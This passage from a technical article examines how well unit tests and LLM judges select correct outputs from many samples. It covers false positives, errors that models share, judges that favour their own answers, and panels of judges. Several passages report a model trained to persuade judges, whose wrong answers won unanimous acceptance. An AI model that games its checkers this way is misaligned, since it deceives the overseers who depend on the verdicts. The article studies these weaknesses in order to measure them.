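Stroebl and colleagues found that this happens with real tests on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They left out tasks on which the original tests and the larger test suites conflicted, so the original tests rejected no correct program and τ was 1. Weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and several could not have matched one draw from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The models date from 2022 to 2024, but the argument doesn't depend on which models one compares.

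One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, an early code model, also turned every number into an integer, changing 2.5 to 2. The original tests used only integers, so the program passed. Such gaps were common, with test precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on those tasks.

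### The best N when wrong answers are costly

In the accept-or-reject formula, the chance of success never falls as N grows. But the chance of submitting a wrong answer rises too, and a buggy program that the verifier accepts may do more harm than a correct program does good.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimate that 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the user stops at the first program that passes. The table follows from these figures, with the value of a correct program set to 1 in the last column.

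| Draw | Chance it yields a correct program | Chance it yields a wrong one that passes | Worth making if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two draws. If it does twice as much harm, one draw is best, and if it does ten times as much, the user is better off not using the model. With unlimited draws, the user would get a correct program on 72% of tasks instead of 56%, and a wrong one on 28% instead of 11%.

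The best N is finite because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. On a single task, the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances is the same on every draw, so the best choice is either to keep drawing until something passes or never to start. Across many tasks, those where nothing has passed after a few draws are mostly hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

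Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly, using 200 programs per HumanEval task and ignoring the computation used. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best N was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At lower penalties, the best N varied more. It was much higher for the Code Llama models because their errors built up slowly, while those of Llama 3.1 70B built up quickly. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference.

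*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts checked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted and found a higher share of wrong ones on problems that had needed more attempts. This can happen even with a good verifier. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Then 18% of the passing answers are wrong on a problem where one answer in ten passes, and 80% are wrong where only one in forty passes.

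An earlier paper, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), compared automatic grading with grading by hand and found a gap at every N tested. More sampling did not remove the wrong solutions that the automatic check accepted.

### Stronger models' mistakes pass more often

Weaker models have lower precision, but a smaller share of their wrong programs pass. That share is 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The seventeen models that Iyengar compared ranked almost the same by accuracy as by this share.

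Strong models still do better because they write few wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and each writes 1,000 programs, the weak model will write about 900 wrong programs and the strong one about 100.

| | Correct, and pass | Wrong | Wrong, but pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (f = 1.5%) | 100 | 900 | 13.5 | 88% |
| Strong model (f = 31%) | 900 | 100 | 31 | 97% |

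The strong model's f is 21 times higher, which on its own would lower precision. But its odds of being right are 81 times higher, so its precision is still higher.

A likely reason for the higher f is that a weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's wrong program handles those inputs but fails on an unusual case. The tests also leave out that case, so the program and the tests share an error.

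Part of the problem is easier to fix for verifiers that give scores than for pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still did so. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores, whether they were right or wrong.

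### Current models on harder tasks

Better models have higher precision on the same tasks, but people also give them harder tasks, where p is lower and tests cover less of what can go wrong. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined fixes by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's hidden tests accepted 85.0% of these fixes. For each accepted fix, a language model then searched for a new test that the official fix would pass and Opus's fix would fail. After this search, 58.2% of the issues still had an accepted fix, so the original tests had a precision of about 68%.

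That estimate could be off in either direction, because a fix may differ from the official one on an input the issue never mentioned, and the search may miss real faults. Even so, nearly a third of the passing fixes behaved differently from the official ones on some input.

Machine-checked proofs would cover all inputs, but they need formal specifications. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit by other language models. Most of the failures covered only part of the required behavior. A program can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be wrong, so proofs can also produce false positives.

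Tests can be much better than this on short, self-contained problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) rechecked 216 repaired programs that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solutions. The official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, ran its full hidden test suites on them and rejected four, or 1.85%.

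## What happens when the verifier shares the generator's errors?

Shared errors shrink the gain from selection, but they reverse it only if worse candidates tend to score higher than better ones. This requires the verifier to overrate flawed candidates by more than the flaws lower their quality, so making the same mistakes as the generator is not enough by itself.

### When quality comes in degrees

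The examples of noisy scores so far treated the verifier's error as independent of the candidate's quality. To drop that assumption, let the score be quality plus an error. Among candidates for the same task, quality has standard deviation σq, the error has standard deviation σe, and the correlation between quality and error is c. The within-task correlation r then follows in three steps:

1. The covariance of score and quality is σq² + cσqσe.
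2. The variance of the score is σq² + σe² + 2cσqσe.
3. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of score and quality gives

r = (σq + cσe) / √(σq² + σe² + 2cσqσe)

In the normal model the gain is still r × σq × m(N), so it is positive as long as c is above −σq/σe. The table uses σq = 1, σe = 2 and sixteen candidates.

| c | r | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
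| −0.2 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| −0.4 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.22 |

A negative c means that the verifier overrates candidates with the flaws this generator produces. Suppose the generator writes summaries, and the worst ones contain invented details. A verifier that scores detailed summaries higher will overrate the worst ones most. If another generator's bad summaries are garbled instead, the same verifier may have a c of zero or above, so c has to be measured for each pair of generator and verifier.

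If an invented detail lowers a summary's quality by 10 points and the verifier scores such summaries 6 points too high, they still score 4 points below similar summaries without invented details, so selection tends to avoid them. If the verifier scores them 14 points too high, they score 4 points above those summaries, and selection favors them.

The gain can't be negative when the verifier's errors vary less than the candidates' quality (σe below σq), because c would have to be below −1. The risk of a negative gain grows as the candidates become more similar in quality or the verifier becomes noisier. When σe is four times σq, a c of −0.25 is enough to remove the gain.

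A verifier that misses a flaw does less harm than one that rewards it. Suppose half of the variance in quality comes from flaws the verifier can't detect, and these are independent of the flaws it can. With the same noise as before, r falls from 0.45 to 0.24 and the gain from 0.79 to 0.42. If the verifier could detect none of the flaws, the gain would be zero. The gain would be negative only if candidates that look better on what the verifier can assess tended to be worse in other respects.

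### When answers are right or wrong

Suppose a judge answers a four-option question itself and accepts a candidate that gives the same answer. The generator is right 30% of the time and the judge 60%. The judge accepts a candidate when both answers are right or both are the same wrong option, so its precision is the share of matches in which both are right.

If their errors are independent, both are right on 18% of questions and both are wrong on 28%. They choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, or 9% of all questions, which gives a precision of 0.66.

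Now suppose the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the judge is right on 90% of the questions the generator gets right. For the judge's overall accuracy to stay at 60%, it must be right on 47% of the questions the generator gets wrong. Both models are then wrong on 37% of all questions, and precision depends on how often they choose the same wrong option.

| Relation between the errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Precision |
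|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Same hard questions, match in a third of joint failures | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Same hard questions, match in 60% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Same hard questions, always match | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Judge always repeats the generator, right or wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Precision falls when the judge and the generator choose the same wrong answer. Errors on the same questions don't lower precision by themselves, and here they raise it slightly, because the two models are also right together more often. Even with shared wrong answers, precision stays above the generator's 0.30 until the judge always repeats the generator, when the judge's own accuracy is also 0.30.

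The gain survives as long as the judge's own answer matches right answers more often than wrong ones, so that its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. This condition can fail on a question where both models share a misconception. Suppose the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time and a common wrong answer 70% of the time, while the judge gives them 20% and 80% of the time. The judge then accepts 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so only about 10% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30% before selection. A verifier can therefore improve accuracy on average but reduce it on questions where both models tend to make the same mistake.

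A precision of 0.55 is also lower than the judge's own accuracy of 0.60, so the user would do better to return the judge's answer and ignore the generator. If the judge solves each question once and compares all the candidates with that answer, even unlimited draws can't raise the success rate above 0.60, because the judge accepts only candidates that match its own answer.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

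The 60% in the table is close to what researchers have measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

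Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options mislead almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that different models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly over the wrong options. The cause of the agreement doesn't matter for selection, because a judge that chose the misleading option will accept it from any generator.

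Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement between models when they are wrong. Two models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

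Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that two models would reach through accuracy alone:

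CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With four options, two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ have an expected agreement of p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/3. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

CAPA doesn't measure how much harm the similarity does, because it also counts agreement on right answers. In the table above, precision is 0.69 in the row where CAPA is 0.17, and lower for independent errors, where CAPA is zero. Predicting the effect on selection requires knowing how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

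Newer models show the same overlap. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models from 20 providers, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They compared each pair's shared wrong answers with the number expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers coincided. On a scale where 0 is the expected number and 1 is complete agreement, even the least similar fifth of pairs averaged 0.09, and the most similar fifth averaged 0.17. Some of the excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model, since the expected number does not account for difficulty.

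They estimated how similar two models were by how well the models' replies to unrelated chat prompts compressed together, after adjusting for length and character frequencies. This method needs no answer key, but it was a modest predictor of shared wrong answers, which had an average correlation of −0.22 with dissimilarity.

Choosing a judge from another company therefore makes its errors only slightly more independent of the generator's. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, recorded which questions fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

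Numerical estimates show how such shared errors affect selection when answers vary in how close they are to correct. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave fifteen small models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. A model's repeated estimates for one problem scattered independently around that model's average. But different models' averages tended to miss in the same direction, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 across problems by measures that limit the influence of outliers.

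Suppose the true value is 1 million, the generator's estimates center on 100 million, and the judge gives higher scores to candidates closer to its own estimate. With enough candidates, the selected one will be close to the judge's estimate. If the judge's estimate is 10 million, selection removes half of the error on a logarithmic scale. If it is 100 million, selection gives no improvement on average, and if it is 1 billion, selection makes the answer worse. A judge biased in the same direction as the generator can therefore still help if its bias is smaller.

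### Does similarity reduce the gain?

The most direct test is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which 37 models solved problems from nine tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions, and judged one another's solutions. The researchers defined verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. The gain from rejection sampling approaches this value as the number of draws grows. They checked the measure on 144 generator-verifier pairs by drawing up to ten solutions until the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted the actual gains, and predicted them better with ten attempts than with three.

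Models gained least from judging their own solutions, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were therefore better judges of other families' work, but no better at improving their own.

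Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the solutions for twelve of the models. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more often it accepted wrong ones, both within and across model families. Across families, the gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

Part of the advantage of judges from other model families could arise simply because a strong model that judges its own work starts from high accuracy and has less room to improve. Its wrong answers may also be harder for any judge to catch, as Iyengar found for programs and unit tests. The averages do not separate these effects from shared errors, but the medical-image experiment by Jin and colleagues does, because it adjusts for how hard each generator's errors are to catch.

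Models that check their work while solving a problem also leave fewer mistakes for a later check to find. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The older models gained something from judging their own solutions, but the newer ones gained almost nothing. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognize, those that remain are mostly ones it can't. In both Qwen families, training for reasoning made the models better at solving problems and at judging other families' solutions, but reduced what they gained from judging their own.

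The gains also depended on the task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions of factual knowledge. A judge can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, even if it couldn't solve the puzzle. To check an answer about which of two chemical compounds boils first, it mostly needs the knowledge it would use to answer the question itself, so a gap in that knowledge causes the same error in answering and in judging.

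Even frontier models differ enough for their agreement to be informative. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that other models agreed with beat having the generator, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge its own answers. This comparison also includes the benefit of having more than one judge. In a separate test, agreement remained useful with a panel of two Claude models and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

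### A better judge or a different one?

A judge's accuracy can matter more than its model family. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess the same claims and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

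Their formula for joint acceptance explains why. If each of two models accepts 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 6.3%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when judges assessed programs written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B. About 30% of the programs were correct, as measured by hidden unit tests. Precision in the table follows from that figure and the two acceptance rates.

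| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, the generator itself | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, another family | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, same family but larger | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge from another family did worse than the generator judging itself, and the larger judge from the same family did best. The rates are rough because each of the three runs had about 70 wrong programs, but the differences are large.

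These figures also overstate what the self-judge adds. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among sixteen of its own programs for each of 120 problems, the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, a much smaller gain than a precision of 0.46 would suggest. This is probably because the judge, like Landesberg's with chat replies, was better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at choosing among programs for the same problem.

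### Judges that favor their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers too highly. If it raises every candidate's score equally, it doesn't change their ranking, so it matters mainly when the candidates come from several models or the judge uses a fixed threshold.

Goel and colleagues found that judges also favor models similar to themselves. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama-3.1-70B). After the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy, similarity still correlated with the judges' marks, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.65.

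If a judge passes more answers from one of two equally accurate models, it is accepting more of that model's right answers, more of its wrong ones, or both. Only accepting more wrong answers reduces the selection gain, and average marks don't show whether the judge did that. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish that similarity to the judge causes the higher marks.

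In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model, including those with the weakest answers, ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. A weak judge may therefore pick its own poor answer over a better one from another model.

Other studies found little or no self-preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus. Only one model in the experiment judged itself, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong pattern of frontier judges grading their own model families more leniently.

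A judge's tendency to accept its own wrong answers affects selection more directly. The lenient verifier from the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, for a precision of 0.66. Suppose the verifier generated the wrong answers itself, and its odds of accepting them rise by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5, the range Jin and colleagues measured. At 2.3, the false positive rate becomes 0.37 and precision falls to 0.51. At 8.5, the false positive rate becomes 0.68 and precision falls to 0.36, which leaves only a small gain from selection.

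### Having the judge answer first

A judge may repeat the generator's mistake because it would have made the same mistake on its own, or because seeing the generator's answer influenced it. To counter this influence, the judge solves the problem before it uses the candidate, then accepts the candidate only if the two final answers match exactly.

Zhou proves a limit on the false positive rate of such a judge. It can accept a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer itself, so

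false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems where the candidate is wrong

In the four-option example, the judge was right on 47% of the questions the generator got wrong, so the limit is 0.53. The actual rate is 0.32 if the models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and it reaches the limit if they always do.

The independence bound requires the judge's own answer to be independent of the candidate it sees, but the two models' errors don't have to be independent. Shared errors lower the judge's accuracy on the problems the generator fails, which raises the limit. Using the judge's overall accuracy of 60% would give a limit of 0.40, which is too low if the two models always match.

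If a judge accepts more wrong answers than the bound allows, the candidate answers must have influenced it. Zhou found a clear case with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The model could solve 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should have been at most 7%. But it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when instructed to solve each problem independently before scoring the answer. The rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though the candidate remained visible throughout.

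That comparison used 128 problems. On the full set of 1,319, Zhou hid the candidate answer until the judge had finished its own solution, and the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. The method also worked when the answers came from another model family. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two versions of Gemma-3-12B when it scored them directly, but no more than 1% when it solved the problems first.

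The conditions were unusually favorable. The generator had to answer without writing out its reasoning and was right only about 20% of the time on the full set. Its training had also rewarded it for persuading the judge, which made its wrong answers more convincing. The judge was allowed to reason and solved 93% of the problems, so a user could have returned its answers instead. The experiment shows that a candidate can mislead a judge that can find the right answer, but not that selection with such a judge beats using the judge as the generator.

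Having the judge answer first can backfire when it can't solve the problem. In the experiment with sixteen programs per problem, Zhou compared the share of kept programs that the judge accepted with the share that passed the hidden tests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, answering first cut the difference from 38 percentage points to 23. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 59 points to 64. A smaller difference means the judge overstates the programs' quality less, which doesn't necessarily mean it picks better ones.

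All the models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The bound also applies only when final answers can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and most written proofs. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a marking scheme or a set of tests before using the candidate, but has not tried this.

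## Do more judges or more generators restore the gain?

More judges and more generators both help, but much less than they would if models failed independently. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors each makes separately but not the ones they share. A second generator adds coverage mainly on tasks the first one usually fails.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Suppose J judges score every candidate, and the user keeps the one with the highest average score. Each judge's error has variance σe², and the errors of two judges on the same candidate have an average correlation of ρ. The error in the average score follows in three steps:

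1. The sum of the J errors contains J variances of σe² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσe².
2. Averaging divides the sum by J, and so its variance by J², which leaves σe²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.
3. If the errors were independent, n judges would leave σe²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This n is the effective number of judges. It equals J when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. When ρ is positive, n never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965. Kohli applied it to judges' votes, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, applied it to scores in best-of-N selection.

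The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The table shows the effect this correlation would have in the earlier example of sixteen candidates, where quality has a spread of 1 and each judge's error has a spread of 2.

| Judges | Effective number | r | Gain | r if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
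| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1 |

Nine judges raise the gain by a third. Five achieve most of that, and going from nine to 32 adds almost nothing.

Kohli's figure is for errors across different questions, while selection depends on errors across candidates for the same task. If all the judges overrate every candidate for a task equally, their errors correlate but the choice doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab studied selection directly and found that a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. However, they measured quality with another reward model, and its errors can look like errors shared by all four, so the true number may be higher.

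### What the panels got wrong together

Kohli's 1,000 questions asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 questions and wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51 questions they all got wrong, the judges also chose the same wrong answer, so 29 of their 319 unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong.

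On the main question set, the majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. A simulation with independent errors predicted 94%. On two similar question sets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Without labeled questions, a user can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice. But six of the nine judges lowered the panel's accuracy on the main set, and removing just Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

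Some of these questions are ambiguous, and the human annotators also disagreed about them, but this explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. By the same measure, ten human labels per question would be equivalent to between four and six independent labels.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven model families lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

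A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges given questions from the same three collections were worth 1.97 to 2.23 by Kohli's measure. Li, Yu and Li also measured how closely the judges' votes matched the full spread of human answers, such as 60% for one label and 30% for another. The 32 judges matched it about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

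Li and colleagues also found that they could improve panels chosen by accuracy alone. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of its diversity, by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the top six in accuracy, and those they added ranked fifteenth or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so some of the gain in accuracy is probably luck.

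*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar results for grading against a written rubric. Its juries gave each answer the median of their members' grades. No jury was clearly better than its most accurate member on any of seven sets of graded answers.

Afrin and Shihab tested how well panels of judges select answers. A very small generator, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 points more than single judges did on average. A perfect verifier would have reached about 37%. The best single judge reached 7.5%, but the test was too small to establish that the panel was better than that judge. Averaging the judges' scores was more effective at reducing how much the winning score overstated the answer's quality.

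### When asking again lowers precision

A user can also collect several verdicts on one candidate and follow the majority. An answer that fools a judge once will probably fool it again, and may well fool other judges too. Majority voting amplifies these tendencies, so an answer that wins 75% of individual verdicts will almost always win a vote over many verdicts, and one that wins 5% almost never will.

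Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of candidates are correct. Among the wrong ones, 60% each have a 75% chance of being judged correct in any one verdict, and the rest have a 5% chance. The false positive rate is therefore 0.47 with one verdict and approaches 0.60 as more verdicts are added to the vote. The effect on precision also depends on how often the correct candidates are accepted.

| Correct candidates | True positive rate, one verdict | Large vote | Precision, one verdict | Large vote |
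|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Each passes 60% of the time | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Voting lowers precision exactly when it raises the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. In both rows, it multiplies the false positive rate by 1.28. In the first row, it leaves the true positive rate unchanged, so precision falls. In the second, it multiplies the true positive rate by 1.67, so precision rises, but only with many verdicts. With nine verdicts, precision is still 0.46.

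To test whether real judges meet this condition, Iyengar used published verdicts by eight judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Each verdict came from a judge drawn at random. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the false positive rate from 0.507 to 0.534, a factor of 1.052, and the true positive rate from 0.931 to 0.955, a factor of only 1.026. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a vote could not remove them.

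The harm was small, however. Nine verdicts lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved (0.717 against 0.718). The share of problems with a correct final choice changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra computation brought little benefit.

They helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the majority of nine cut the false positive rate by a quarter and raised the true positive rate by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates per question, 3.3 with sixteen and 4.8 with 64.

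Extra verdicts also use computation that could produce more candidates. Iyengar assumed that a verdict takes as much computation as a candidate and compared fixed rules with the best split of the budget. Always asking for nine verdicts scored 1.7 points below the best split on MATH-500 and 3.8 below it on GPQA, while always asking for one scored 0.1 and 2.6 below. So even on GPQA, where nine verdicts helped at a given number of candidates, they often didn't help enough to justify the computation. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) likewise concludes that a repeated call is worth making only if it improves quality enough to make up for the items that no longer fit in the budget.

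### Requiring every check to pass

A stricter rule keeps an answer only if every check accepts it. The olympiad system applied this rule to its sixteen verdicts per proof. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* works out how correlation weakens the rule. Suppose half the candidates are correct, every correct candidate passes every check, and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. Two independent checks would both accept 9% of the wrong answers. If their verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21, or 15.3%.

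| Checks | Precision if independent | Precision with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

Each further check helps less because the wrong answers that reach it have already passed the earlier ones and tend to be the most convincing. If some wrong answers pass every check, precision eventually stops rising. In this example, it could not exceed 91% if 10% of wrong answers always passed.

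Extra checks can also do harm when they sometimes reject correct answers. In another example from the same paper, a single check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Yet precision eventually falls toward zero as the user adds checks, because hardly any correct answers pass all of them, while some wrong answers nearly always do.

### Why disagreement doesn't reveal a shared error

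The level of agreement among judges is not a safe guide to whether their scores are right. Suppose every judge gives ten extra points to answers that cite a source, whether or not the source supports the claim. Their scores would be the same if citing a source did make an answer ten points better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can separate true quality from an error that all the judges share. Separating them requires either outside evidence, such as a test result or a human assessment, or an assumption about the errors.

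A panel whose judges disagree more can be the better one. Suppose two panels of five judges each score sixteen candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 1. Each judge's error has a variance of 4, made up of a part shared by the whole panel and a part specific to that judge.

| Shared part | Separate part | Disagreement (expected variance across judges) | Variance of averaged error | Gain |
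|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.10 |

The judges in the second panel disagree three times as much, but their averaged error has half the variance, because averaging cancels much of the error that differs between judges but leaves the error they share.

### Unanimous and still wrong

Requiring judges from different model families to agree gives little protection when each is lenient. Zhou collected wrong answers to school mathematics problems from a model trained with rewards for convincing a judge. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B unanimously accepted 55% of these wrong answers in one training run, and 65% on average over three runs.

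Shared errors explain only a small part of the 55%. Individually, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so all three would have accepted 47% even if their errors were independent. Before the training, their individual rates were 65%, 48% and 76%. With independent errors, the panel would have accepted 24%, but it accepted 44%, so shared errors mattered more for the ordinary wrong answers than for the persuasive ones.

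After the training, the panel accepted about 64% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. Selecting with it would have raised accuracy from about 20% to 23%, compared with 22% for the Llama judge alone.

Requiring all three judges to agree helped more with computer programs. For programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written without such training, the strictest judge accepted 26% of the wrong ones, while all three accepted 16%. That was still 2.4 times as many as all three would have accepted if their errors were independent.

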